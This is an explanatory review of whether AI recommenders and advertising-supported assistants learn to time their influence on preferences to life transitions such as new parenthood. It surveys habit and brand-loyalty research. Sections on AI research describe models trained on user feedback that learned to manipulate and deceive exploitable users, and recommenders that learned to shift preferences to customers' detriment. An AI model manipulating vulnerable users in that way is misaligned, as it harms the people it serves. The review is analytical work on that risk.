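# AI systems that shift user preferences during moments of life transition

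## The question and the terms it needs

A life transition is an event, such as a house move, a birth, an illness, a bereavement or a change of job, that disrupts a person's daily circumstances. Old routines stop fitting, and people have to reconsider habitual choices like which supermarket to use, which doctor to see and how to spend the evening. Many now make these choices using software that companies train to raise some score, such as clicks, sales or user ratings. Researchers in AI safety have asked for several years whether such software learns to change what people want, since some wants are easier or more profitable to serve than others. A narrower question is whether it would learn to influence people most strongly just after a transition, when a change of preference may be easy to cause and slow to undo.

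A parent might be awake at two in the morning with a newborn who will not settle. Her social media feed shows her a swaddle, then a sleep course, then a bassinet at nearly $2,000. She asks a chat assistant why the baby wakes every forty minutes and finds a labelled advertisement under the answer. Chabeli Carrazana, a reporter at the news site The 19th, described a similar feed in a 2026 podcast episode, The Longest Shortest Time's *How the Algorithm Exploits New Parents*. Carrazana had ordered swaddle after swaddle for her own son. Dozens of mothers told her similar stories of scrolling late at night, finding a product that promised to stop the crying and, often, later feeling bamboozled. According to Marketplace's *The algorithm knows you have a baby, and it will exploit that* (2026), advertisers target new parents because these parents have less brand loyalty and worry about how well they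 are doing.

Advertisements beside a chat assistant's answers are newer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began selling them in early 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the company's position that advertising does not influence the answers and that placement checks help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. A question about a baby's sleep, asked in the middle of the night, is a borderline case of such a context.

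The same phone also helps her. *Can AI apps be a mum’s second brain?* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a survey in which two in three parents felt that AI had reduced their mental load, the work of keeping track of school dates, bills and appointments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he cannot imagine working out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*). The survey is stronger evidence because Altman sells the product, but it too recorded only how parents felt.

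If the swaddle works and the parent would have bought it just as gladly after a full night's sleep, the feed has saved her an hour of searching. But if she would have refused the bassinet at noon, and the advertisement reached her at two in the morning because people in her position buy more readily then, she bought it because of the timing. After a few months of such nights, she may also come to favour buying something as the first answer to any trouble with the child, and may still do so when the child is four. To say whether that change was help or exploitation, one would have to know what she would have come to want anyway and what she thinks of the change.

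### Habits, preferences and the systems that act on them

A habit is a behaviour that a familiar cue triggers with little deliberation. Before the birth, the sight of the station kiosk was enough to make this parent buy a coffee. Without the commute, that cue is gone. In psychology, the habit discontinuity hypothesis is the claim that attempts to change behaviour work better soon after such a break. The transition window is the limited period before habits settle again.

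A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, as when the parent likes the kiosk's coffee better than the supermarket's. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines it more broadly as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. That definition would include many habits. The narrower one is more useful here because a person can lose a habit and keep the preference. For example, the parent who no longer passes the kiosk may still prefer its coffee.

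Different ways of finding out what someone prefers can give different answers. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour, as when a platform treats the forty seconds a parent spends on a video of a sick infant as a sign that she likes such videos. A stated preference is what the person reports when asked, and the same parent may well say she would rather see none. An idealised preference, as Franklin and colleagues call it, is what she would favour on reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. She might then want one such video, from a paediatrician, listing the warning signs.

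A platform that follows what users do rather than what they say they want often gets more engagement to sell. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, said in the Los Angeles Times' *For pregnant women the internet can be a nightmare* (2022) that users do not necessarily want to watch miscarriages or dying babies, but find it hard to look away.

A preference shift is a change in what a person favours, whatever caused it. For example, a parent who used to like second-hand furniture comes to like new. Parenthood changes preferences even without software, so much of the shift would have happened anyway. That part is the natural shift, and only the difference from it counts as the system's influence. Nobody can observe the natural shift directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximate it by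 asking how a user's preferences would change if the software showed items at random. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare the system with one that always does nothing. Either baseline has to allow for behaviour also forming preferences, as when a parent buys a bassinet in desperation and comes to like the brand. This loop is central to Franklin and colleagues' account.

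The remaining terms describe the software.

- An **optimizing system** is one whose behaviour developers adjust by training to raise a measured score, such as a shop's ranking program that they retrain every night on the day's sales.
- A **recommender system** is software that chooses which items to show each user, such as the feed that put a bassinet between two friends' holiday photographs.
- **Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely: a program tries bassinet advertisements at different hours and comes to show more of them at the hours that sell.
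- **Reward** is the number that this training raises, for instance one point for each click.
- The **horizon** is how far into the future training counts reward: with a horizon of one night, only tonight's click matters, while with a horizon of a year, so do twelve months of orders.

If r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later, a system with horizon H learns to raise the expected value of r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1). Anything that happens after step H−1 has no effect on what it learns.

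### Transitions, traits and moods

Susceptibility is the probability that a given attempt at influence changes a given person at a given time. It can be high for different reasons. A credulous person is easy to persuade whether or not they are going through a transition, while a tired person is easy to persuade until they rest. Someone in a transition window may be neither credulous nor tired, yet be open for some weeks or months to suggestions that would not have affected them when their routine was settled. Timed influence here means influence that is stronger, or different, because the person is in that window.

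The parent at two in the morning may be all of these at once, so if she buys the bassinet, tiredness alone could explain it. To show timed influence, someone would have to compare how a system treats her with how it treats an equally tired, equally trusting person whose life has not just changed, or with how it treated her a year earlier.

Research on AI systems has not always kept these apart, and often had no need to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were made easy to exploit. In the simulated therapy conversations, those users had a background that implied a gullible or overdependent character, which is a trait rather than a life transition. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations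 with Anthropic's assistant Claude, did include significant life transitions, but grouped them with mental health crises and social isolation under a general heading of vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. This figure doesn't estimate how many users are in transition, because "severe" on the study's scale means something like an acute crisis, while major life disruption falls under "moderate", the level below.

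Moods and transitions also differ in what they can change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants to eat right now without changing their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness can change that wish. The wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and meta-preferences are normally more stable than ordinary preferences. If a transition can make even meta-preferences easier to change, influence during that transition may have deeper effects than influence during a passing mood.

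### Three kinds of targeting

Commentary on new parents and "the algorithm" tends to conflate three ways a particular person can come to be influenced at a particular time.

A marketer can deliberately target people in a life transition. A baby-goods company that buys advertisements for an audience of expectant mothers has chosen whom to reach, and someone on its staff could name that audience. Carrazana's reporting is mostly about this kind of targeting, although the titles of both broadcasts blame an algorithm.

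An operator, the business that deploys an AI assistant and writes its instructions, can tell the assistant to influence users' preferences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chat agents that a business pays for and that a user opens by clicking on an advertisement. If a shop told such an agent to recommend its most expensive bassinet to anyone who mentions a first child, the influence would come from that instruction. Users have some defence if they think to use it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, in tests of sponsored recommendations in twelve language models, a user's request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect in every model, except for harmful sponsored products, which still call for policy.

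A system can also learn to shift preferences without anyone intending it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how an online shop might deploy a recommender to increase sales and find that it has learned to change customers' preferences to their detriment. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) single out this case because AI systems keep turning out to have capabilities that their designers did not foresee. It is also the hardest case to document. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs.

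Real advertising mixes deliberate and learned targeting. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes Google's Performance Max, a type of campaign in which the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some images, and the platform's software works out delivery. A bassinet maker could ask only for sales. If the software then found buyers among parents of newborns at two in the morning, nobody at the company or at Google would have chosen to target them. Evidence that marketers deliberately target new parents is therefore weak evidence that systems learn to do so, and a rule against buying lists of expectant mothers would not stop learned targeting.

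### The argument, stated in steps

The concern about learned targeting at life transitions rests on five premises.

1. Life transitions loosen habits.
2. Influence during the transition window can change preferences, and the change lasts.
3. An optimizing system can tell who is in transition.
4. The system's training rewards lasting preference shifts.
5. Training finds the strategy that earns this reward.

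The conclusion is that such systems will tend to time their influence to life transitions without anyone intending it.

Each premise makes a separate claim. Loosened habits do not by themselves mean changed preferences, since a parent who moves house may change supermarkets only because the old one is now twenty miles away. A change in preferences that fades within a few months would give a system little more to gain than an ordinary sale. A system need not have any concept of a birth or a bereavement to detect who is in transition, since a pattern of purchases and waking hours that accompanies such an event might be enough.

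What lasting shifts would add to reward is easiest to see in Qiu and Mei's notation. Let u be a user's present preferences, c the situation, x a product and u′ the preferences the user may come to have. The probability that the user ends up with the product is then

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | u′, c) · P(u′ | u, c),

where the sum runs over all the possible later preferences u′. Shaping preferences means acting on the last factor, the chance that the parent becomes someone to whom the brand appeals. That one change would raise the odds of every later sale, but a system learns from those sales only if its horizon is long enough to include them. Qiu and Mei class this as the deepest of four tiers of commercial influence, below product mentions, the framing of information and the steering of a user's next actions. They found little direct evidence of it in deployed products.

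The step from reward to behaviour is a separate premise because a system may not act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on manipulation, say informally that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour would increase the system's reward during training. A system may still never adopt the behaviour, because it lacks the data, training time or capacity, or because training settled early on another strategy that worked well enough. They add that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so. If people are easier to influence during life transitions, then influencing them at those times is also more likely to increase the system's reward.

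Whether such timing is wrong is a separate, moral question. All five premises could be true of a health service whose software learned that smokers quit most easily just after a move and sent its reminders then, and few people would object. A salesman's deliberate pitch to a frightened patient would be just as bad if all five were false. Qiu and Mei allow that people with little time and too much information may be glad of a system that shows them a relevant product. Ashton and Franklin go further and argue that some preference shifts are welcome even when a recommender caused them, so one has to ask what preferences the user wants to have. They also recognize that a recommender could first change what preferences the user wants to have, and the user would then approve of everything that followed.

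## What life transitions do to habits

The premise that life transitions loosen habits comes from psychology. Most of the researchers who tested it were trying to get commuters to drive less and households to waste less, not to sell products. Leaflets had mostly failed to achieve this. *Habit and Climate Change*, a review of this work, describes information alone as generally ineffective against habits and counts house moves among the better opportunities to change them.

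Sources differ on how much life transitions help attempts to change behaviour. CAST's *Moments of change for low carbon behaviours* (2024), a briefing from a British climate research centre, reports that such attempts tend to be more successful during these transitions. The Department for Transport's *Moments of change* (2025), a UK government review of travel research, found too little evidence to say whether the timing makes a difference. Many studies show that an intervention worked on people who had just moved, but very few also tested it on people who had not.

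### How a cue takes over from a decision

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in stable circumstances. A commuter starting a new job has to decide whether to buy coffee at the station. Each time the commuter buys one, the link between the station and buying coffee gets stronger, and the commuter's intentions matter less. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which people's intentions predicted their behaviour less well in stable contexts. The paper also describes experiments in which people with strong travel habits asked for less information before choosing how to make a journey, even an unfamiliar one.

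Another experiment they describe used stale popcorn. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate far more of it than people with a weak one. In a dark room with no link to the habit, the difference disappeared. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, so the setting must have prompted the extra eating.

When a habit's cue is gone, the action no longer starts automatically and the person has to choose. *The inclusion of habits in the stage model of self-regulated behavior change*, a study of life events and red meat consumption, describes this as a period of reflection in which people are more open to other ways of reaching their goals.

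A habit can persist for weeks after its cue is gone. When the conservation charity WWF moved its UK headquarters from Godalming to Woking, Walker and colleagues (2015) measured how strongly employees felt the impulse to travel as they always had, before the move and one and four weeks after it. Thomas and colleagues report that the impulse weakened among staff in general, including those who kept travelling the same way. But some employees still felt it after four weeks, and its persistence did not predict who changed how they travelled. According to the Department for Transport, location and infrastructure mattered more.

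That fits a warning in Gardner's (2024) review of the field, *What is habit*, that habit is only one influence on behaviour at any given moment. A person can lose a habit and keep behaving the same way because the alternatives are worse.

### From transfer students to Peterborough

An early study, *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005), followed students who had chosen to transfer to a new university and asked them about exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television. Habits tended to survive the transfer when the setting stayed similar, but when it changed, students were more likely to act on their current intentions.

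Verplanken, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Context change and travel mode choice*, combined the habit discontinuity hypothesis with self-activation, the idea that people's values guide them more when something brings those values to mind. They surveyed 433 employees of an English university. Among staff with strong environmental views, those who had moved house within the past year used their cars less than those who had not. The researchers called the twelve-month cutoff arbitrary.

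Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis on a survey of 18,053 people, weighted to represent the UK. After controlling for age, sex, income, social class and type of area, they estimated the probability of driving alone to work at 0.54 one month after moving in, 0.60 after a year and 0.64 after ten years. Strong environmental views were associated with less driving only among recent movers, and the association faded with time. Part of the curve's shape comes from the model, which used the logarithm of time and so makes any rise steep at first and slower later. The model therefore cannot identify a date when the effect of moving ends.

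Both surveys measured people only once, and nobody tried to persuade them, so neither tests the hypothesis that persuasion works better after a transition. The main field test is *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles* (Verplanken and Roy, 2016), which recruited 800 participants in Peterborough, a city in the east of England. Half came from households that had moved within the previous six months, and the other half came from matched households that had not. In each half, some participants received an intervention from staff of a local environmental charity and the others received nothing. According to the project's own summary, SLRG's *HABiT (Habits, attitudes, and behaviours in transition)*, the intervention consisted of a home visit with an interview, free sustainable items, tailored advice and general information. Participants reported how often they did 25 things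 that affect the environment, at the start and again eight weeks later.

This design can isolate the effect of timing. Let M₁ and M₀ be the average outcome among movers with and without the intervention, and N₁ and N₀ the same for people who had stayed put. The extra effect of reaching someone after a move is then

(M₁ − M₀) − (N₁ − N₀).

A study of movers alone yields only M₁ − M₀, which could be just as large for everybody else.

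The difference was positive, and it held when Verplanken and Roy controlled for past behaviour, habit strength, intentions, values and several other measures. SLRG describes the increase in sustainable behaviour as "small but statistically significant" and advises against offering the programme to all movers. Moving had no significant effect of its own on the 25 behaviours, but it did make people in Peterborough slightly easier to persuade.

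The three-month figure comes from the same experiment. In an early conference report, *Habits, attitudes and behaviours in transition (HABITs)*, Roy and Verplanken (2013) found a significant improvement only among people who had received the intervention and had lived in their home for one to thirteen weeks. In a University of Bath press statement, *Capitalise on life transitions to instil change*, Verplanken called life transitions "a real opportunity to influence the choices people make". If that is right, a company selling bassinets should have the same opportunity as an environmental charity.

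### Later tests

The Department for Transport's reviewers screened 6,981 records and kept 18 studies of travel interventions during transitions. Only four compared a transition with other times. One was the Peterborough experiment, which the reviewers set aside because it did not report travel separately from the other behaviours. They also gave it the middle of their three grades for risk of bias.

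The two remaining randomised trials had conflicting results. Schäfer and colleagues (2012) studied people in Munich who had moved or had a first child within the past six months, along with people in stable circumstances. Some received a phone consultation and a free two-day travel ticket. The researchers found no evidence that these worked better on people going through a life event. Ralph and Brown (2019) emailed a travel guide to students about to start graduate courses in Los Angeles. The guide changed how students who moved travelled but had no effect on those who stayed at their old address. The fourth study consisted of interviews in which cyclists tended to name life events as the trigger for cycling more or less.

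Even in the favourable trial, the advice had little effect. Among students who moved, the emailed guide cut driving to campus by 0.84 miles a week. The movers drove 23.9 fewer miles a week than students who had not moved. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to move, but where students lived evidently affected their driving far more than the guide did.

Mitev, Rennison and colleagues (2024) tested the three-month window more directly in *Encouraging water-saving behavior during a "Moment of Change"*. They recruited 186 first-year students in university residences. Students in the intervention group read tips for saving water, wrote "if–then" plans and received a four-minute sand timer for the shower. One wave took part one to two months after starting university and another after five to six months. If the window closes at about three months, the early wave should have responded more, but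 the researchers found no clear sign that it did. Among students with the timer, shower time fell most in the late wave, by about two and a half minutes.

The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest effect of timing. About half the students had dropped out by the third week, which left 14 in the late wave's intervention group. The late wave also lived in larger buildings, so timing was not the only difference between the waves.

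Its measurement results are more troubling for the earlier work. After three weeks, students who received the intervention reported 0.45 points more water-saving behaviour on a five-point scale, but neither their own estimates of shower time nor the water meters in the residences showed an effect. In Peterborough, every outcome was self-reported, and people who have just had a friendly visit and free gifts may well say that they recycle more even if they don't.

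Flattering answers could explain the Peterborough result only if movers gave more of them than their neighbours did, and it is not obvious why they would. One outcome also did not rely on self-reports. TransportXtra's *Changing travel behaviour*, a trade magazine article, quotes a researcher who found that movers were nearly four times as likely as non-movers to sign up for a bicycle-sharing scheme when a new station opened near them. That could still be very few people if hardly anyone signed up. But signing up is a real transaction, which is closer to what an advertiser would count than answers to a questionnaire about recycling.

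### Why a message might work better after a move

Researchers have proposed that a life transition loosens old habits, leaves people needing information, and makes them open to change. These mechanisms can operate together, but each would let an outsider do different things.

Unfreezing has the best support as a description of what happens to habits. The evidence includes the popcorn experiment, the WWF move and an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues (2008), which Travelwest's *The role of habit in travel behaviour* summarises. Eriksson and colleagues interrupted people's car use without any life transition. Afterwards, the strength of people's car habits predicted their driving less well, and their sense of moral obligation predicted it better. It is much less clear that unfreezing explains why interventions work better after a move. The WWF employees whose old impulse faded fastest were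 no more likely to switch. Mitev and colleagues' shower study found that the intervention worked equally well on students with strong and weak habits, but its questions asked about using water at home in general, which almost everyone does without much thought.

The need for information is the most ordinary of the three explanations. Someone new to a town does not know where the buses go, so a bus map is more useful to them than to a long-term resident. This could explain the Los Angeles result and the bicycle sign-ups even if habits had not loosened. It would also limit what an outsider could achieve, because newcomers are open to facts they lack and stop needing them once they know the area.

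A general openness to change would matter most to anyone hoping to shift people's tastes, but it has the least evidence behind it. Verplanken and Roy assumed this mindset without isolating it. In the shower study, readiness to change did not affect how well the intervention worked. Thronicker and Klinger (2019) offered people in Leipzig a package of free travel passes and car-sharing, and neither an upcoming move nor another life change made people more interested in it.

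The limited evidence that transitions change people's mindset suggests that the change is fairly benign. In the surveys by Verplanken and colleagues and by Thomas and colleagues, the people who drove less after a move were those who already cared about the environment, so the move seems to have helped them act on their existing values. None of these studies tested whether a transition makes people equally open to offers that go against their values.

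### People who choose to move

In Peterborough, the researchers could decide who received a visit but not who moved house. People who move may be younger, more restless or more willing to try things, and matching can correct only for measured differences. The thirteen-week result partly eases this concern, because both recent and earlier movers had chosen to move, yet only the recent movers responded. But the researchers derived the thirteen-week cutoff from the same data, and the one later trial to test it did not confirm it.

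Haggar raised a deeper doubt about the role of habit in a 2016 doctoral thesis at Cardiff University. None of the 29 commuters interviewed described choosing their transport out of habit or breaking such a habit. They called familiar journeys habitual, and said that life events had changed how they travelled only when the event affected the purpose of their journey. A new baby changes the commute if a parent now has to reach a nursery by eight, but otherwise may not. On this view, people in transition change their behaviour because they have a new problem to solve, and the loosened habit is incidental.

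Interviews are a weak way to study habits, since a habit is by definition something people do without noticing. Stronger evidence comes from a later study, *Habit discontinuity and student travel mode choice* (Haggar, Whitmarsh and Skippon, 2019), which surveyed 250 students twice, about five and a half months apart, some of whom moved in between. Those who moved changed how they travelled, but they had planned the changes before moving. There was insufficient evidence that newly activated values played a part.

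*Motivations for active commuting*, an interview study of people who had moved home or job, found that some had only vague ideas of how they would get to work, while others had planned the journey in detail and then didn't follow the plan. Some had wanted to walk or cycle but had moved further out to afford a larger house. These accounts count against the idea that people simply move to places that suit the habits they intend to have.

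If people make many of their plans before a move, the best time to influence them may also be before it. The Department for Transport describes a trial in which Guo and Peeta (2020) gave people about to move for a new job in Indiana an interactive map of how easily they could reach shops and other places from each neighbourhood. After the move, they walked on 25% of their shopping trips, against 15% in the control group. The reviewers rated this trial too as at risk of bias. If its result is right, the map could have steered people towards an address that then shaped their journeys for as long as they lived there. This kind of influence works because people make large decisions during transitions and seldom revisit them, so it doesn't require the transition to loosen their habits.

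### How long the window lasts

The best-known estimate of how long the window for changing habits lasts is the three months found in Peterborough, but other estimates vary widely. According to Mitev and colleagues, Schäfer and colleagues suspected that six months after an event is too late to use the disruption, while Thomas and colleagues found traces of an effect after one or even two years. Some of the people interviewed for *Motivations for active commuting* changed how they commuted months after moving. In an overview of research on sustainable lifestyles, the Hot or Cool Institute gives three months as the average time a habit takes to form and lists the timing of the window as an open question.

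Part of the difficulty is that the studies measure different things. How long an old impulse takes to fade, how long advice has an extra effect and how long a new routine takes to settle may all differ. A person's habits also don't all restart on the day of the move. A new commute may settle within a month, while the person may not choose a new dentist until a tooth hurts. It is safer to treat a transition window as several periods of different lengths, one for each routine the event disturbed.

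### Births, illness and bereavement

Almost all of this evidence concerns moves, and most of it concerns travel. In *Understanding When and Why Travel Routines Change*, Friman, Olsson and Johansson Rehn (2025) surveyed people about a wider range of life events. They asked whether people had experienced any of nine events in the past year and how much these had affected their daily travel. Overall, 24% of those who had experienced at least one event reported no change, compared with 18% after the birth of a child and 48% after a child had left home.

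People whose routines had changed reported weaker car habits and a stronger wish to drive less, even if they had not had a life event. Friman and colleagues conclude that habits become easier to change when a routine is disrupted, which a life event may or may not do. Because the survey measured habits only after routines had changed, it is also possible that people with weak habits change their routines more easily. If the conclusion holds, knowing that someone has had a baby is less useful to a persuader than knowing that their routine has changed, which may show in their behaviour.

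New parents can change their travel in opposite directions, which may explain two findings that seem to conflict. Four in five new parents in that survey said their travel had changed. In Munich, however, Schäfer and colleagues found that new parents' average scores for using the car and public transport were close to those of people in stable circumstances, while movers drove less and took public transport more. Lanzendorf interviewed 20 parents of small children for *Key Events and Their Effect on Mobility Biographies* and found that some came to depend on the car, while others kept or increased their use of greener transport. The Food Standards Agency's *Rapid Review of 'Moments of Change'* adds that parenthood tends to make eating more routine, whereas divorce and children leaving home disrupt it. A birth may therefore weaken some habits while new ones form quickly around the baby's feeding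 times.

Illness differs from other transitions because it often removes the option of continuing a habit as well as the cue for it. A person who has to give up driving on medical advice does not need to reconsider whether to drive. In a trial in Queensland, a support programme for older people who were giving up driving led them to leave home and use public transport more, but the increase had disappeared three months later. In Vienna, advice and activity trackers led people who had moved or whose doctors had prescribed exercise to walk on 0.7 more days a week, but this difference had also disappeared by the second follow-up. Neither trial included people in settled circumstances, so neither shows whether the timing helped.

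None of the 18 studies in the Department for Transport's review dealt with bereavement, so the case for including it is by analogy. A partner is part of the setting for dozens of daily actions, such as eating dinner at a certain hour or choosing a television channel, and the partner's death removes all those cues at once.

The analogy is risky for people who are grieving or exhausted, because the hypothesis assumes that a person who has lost a cue will deliberate, and deliberation takes energy. In the Leipzig survey, the odds of being interested in the free travel package were about 60% lower when a move was combined with another life change. The department's reviewers suggest cognitive overload as the reason, and raise the possibility that some disruption helps people change while too much prevents it.

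An exhausted person who has lost a routine might ignore every suggestion, as people in Leipzig seem to have done, or might accept whatever is nearest because choosing is too much effort. The second reaction would make new parents and the bereaved more susceptible than the movers in Peterborough, but for nearly the opposite reason to the one in the hypothesis, since they would be thinking less rather than more.

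Good evidence supports the premise that changing home or workplace loosens habits, though old impulses can persist for weeks. The claim that attempts at influence work better in that period is plausible but weakly supported. The Peterborough and Los Angeles trials found small effects in its favour, the Munich trial found no difference, and the shower study was too small to settle the question. There is evidence that births disrupt habits, but not that they make people more open to influence. For illness and bereavement, the claim is still an extrapolation. These studies mostly measured behaviour, which can change without preferences changing.

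## Whether preferences change as well, and for how long

A person who moves to a new town may start taking the bus to work only because the office car park is full. The move has broken an old habit and changed how they travel, but they still prefer driving and would drive if a parking space became available.

For the second premise to hold, influence during the transition window must change people's preferences, not just their routines, and the change must last. Marketing research comes closer to testing this than research on commuting does. Two brands of coffee are often sold on the same shelf at similar prices, so choosing between them reveals more about taste than taking the bus because the car park is full.

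### What would separate a habit from a preference

Suppose a person chooses an option whenever

v + h·L − c > 0.

Here v is how much they like the option compared with the next best one, and c is the extra cost or trouble of choosing it. L is 1 if they chose it last time and 0 if not, and h is the pull of having chosen it before, which includes habit. Only a change in v is a preference shift. A house move can raise c overnight, as the full car park did, and reduce h to almost nothing because the old cues are gone.

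An observer could look for such a shift by restoring the earlier conditions. If the car park gains fifty spaces and the person returns to driving, they probably preferred driving all along. If they stay on the bus, they may have come to like it, or they may just have formed a habit of catching it. Their choice after a long break from work could help distinguish the two, because the break would weaken the habit and both options would be equally easy.

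Even this does not settle whether preferences have changed. The passenger might like the bus, or might be too busy to notice that the car park has spaces again. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that nobody can infer both people's preferences and how rational they are from their behaviour without further assumptions.

Hurricanes provide something close to the car park test. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, by Levine and Seiler, uses the rush for bottled water before a storm, when shops run out and households buy whatever brand is left. A few weeks later, the usual brand is back on the shelf. According to VoxEU's *Identifying state dependence in brand choice*, loyalty fell sharply during the shortage, but households went straight back to their earlier buying pattern afterwards. Having bought another brand had no detectable effect on what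 they bought next.

This matters to anyone hoping that one well-timed sale will create a repeat customer. Levine and Seiler explain that a firm can attract people with a temporary discount and rely on their loyalty after raising the price if past purchases strongly affect later ones. But if loyalty mostly reflects tastes people already had, they leave when the discount ends.

People may care unusually little about which brand of bottled water they buy, and other research does find that buying a brand makes people more likely to buy it again. *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* reports that this effect remains after allowing for differences in taste and ruling out explanations such as consumers still searching or learning. That result relies on a statistical model to separate taste from the effect of past purchases, whereas the storms forced people to switch.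 The hurricane study is therefore more convincing about water, but it cannot rule out a small effect and provides little evidence about prams.

### Life events and new brands

*Life Status Changes and Changes in Consumer Preferences and Satisfaction* (Andreasen, 1984) was an early attempt to connect changes in people's circumstances with changes in their brand preferences. Andreasen urged marketers to use such changes in circumstances to predict what people would buy. Mathur, Lee and Moschis (2006) followed this suggestion in *Life-changing events and marketing opportunities*. They mailed questionnaires to 10,000 American adults, received 1,534 back and analysed 866, including everyone who had gone through two or more life events in the previous six months. They sorted the respondents they analysed into four groups by the life events they had experienced or expected. The groups differed on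 18 of 24 consumer behaviours.

The groups also differed in age. The average was 63 in one group, where many people had retired or become grandparents, and 42 in another, where most lived with a partner and children. People of those ages shop differently anyway. Mathur and colleagues also counted a behaviour as changed whether someone had taken it up last month or several years earlier, so their comparison cannot show that the event came first. Some of the behaviours, such as moving into a retirement home, depend more on need than on taste.

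*Life events and brand preference changes* (Mathur, Moschis and Lee, 2003) proposes that people change brands partly to adjust to new conditions and partly to cope with stress, and reports data that support this. If coping is the main reason, some of the changes might fade as the stress does.

Wood (2010), in *The Comfort Food Fallacy*, found that people whose lives are changing are more likely to choose unfamiliar things, although most people expect them to reach for old favourites. According to a summary of the experiments, *No comfort in comfort foods during tough economic times, study finds* (2009), participants rated how much their lives were changing and later chose between a popular American potato chip and an unfamiliar British crisp, in flavours such as Camembert and plum. Those whose lives were changing more were more likely to choose the British crisp. The same pattern appeared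 with songs and films.

In another of the experiments, some participants listed eight big changes in their lives and others listed two. Those who listed eight were more likely to choose something unfamiliar, whether the changes were good or bad. Writing a list does not remove old cues, so loosened habits cannot explain this result. It is better evidence for a general openness to change than the studies of movers. But trying a plum-flavoured crisp once is not the same as preferring it, and someone who is open to one company's new product this week may be just as open to a rival's next week.

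Purchase records show a less uniform pattern. In a three-year consumer panel, life events affected the share of spending that went to people's favourite brand. For some purchases, people became keener to try new products and spent a smaller share on the favourite, while for others they became less interested in variety and in comparing prices, and spent a larger share on it. First-time events had stronger effects than repeated ones. A company whose brand someone already likes may therefore gain from a transition without changing that person's preferences.

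Diet seems harder to change than brand choices. Hut and Oster (2018), in *Changes in Household Diet*, studied the grocery purchases of about 160,000 American households, tracked for an average of four years each. They asked 17 doctors whether each type of food was a good or bad source of calories, and used the answers to score each household's shopping from −1 to 1. Marriage, divorce and a child's departure had no significant effect on the score. Diets worsened very slightly for a short time after a birth. They improved slightly after retirement or job loss, but the improvement may have begun before the event. A diabetes diagnosis, which gives people a strong reason to eat differently, raised the score by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

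Hut and Oster also trained a program to predict which households would make a large, sustained improvement. They measured its accuracy by the probability that it would rank a household that improved above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The program scored 0.53 using events alone and 0.73 using what the household already ate. In the journal version, Hut and Oster (2022) also looked for diets that became worse and again found that change was unusual.

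These results don't rule out brand switching, because a household that moves from one cola to another keeps the same diet score. The data also leave out restaurant meals and perhaps half of all shopping trips. Still, the results suggest that a transition may more easily change which biscuits people buy than how many they want.

### Migrants and their old brands

The best evidence on how long brand preferences last comes from Americans who moved between states. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined people's purchase records with their residential histories. Brands that dominate one part of the country can be minor in another. Migrants and lifelong residents of the same place face the same shops, prices and advertisements, so any remaining difference in what they buy points to where the migrants used to live.

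About 60% of the gap between the old home and the new one closed as soon as people moved. More than half of the remaining 40% was still there 20 years later.

Suppose a coffee brand has 60% of sales in the state people leave and 20% in the state they move to. When they arrive, 24 percentage points of that 40-point gap would close at once, so the brand would make up about 36% of their coffee purchases, still 16 points more than among their new neighbours. Twenty years later, it would still make up more than 28%.

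Much of the immediate change resembles the commuter's switch to the bus, since the new shops may stock less of the old brand or charge more for it. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the slow part of the change to brand preferences, which supports the claim that such preferences are slow to undo. It fits less well with the claim that a transition makes them easy to change, because much of these people's old taste in groceries survived a move to another state. Some of the immediate 60% could be a quick change of taste in the first months, but the products on offer, prices and advertising all changed at the same time.

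The findings on migrants and water buyers are consistent if each purchase strengthens a preference only slightly. A few weeks of buying another brand would then have no visible effect, while years of buying it would create a preference that lasts for decades. If so, a seller who reaches someone during a transition gains little from a single sale and much more from starting a long series of them. A house move is more likely to start such a series than a hurricane, because the old option may never become available again.

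### How a first choice lasts

A newcomer who joins the gym nearest the office may still go there five years later out of habit, with leaving work at six as the cue, or because the contract is expensive to break. In either case, the person may not like this gym more than any other, and might leave without regret if the office moved or the contract ran out.

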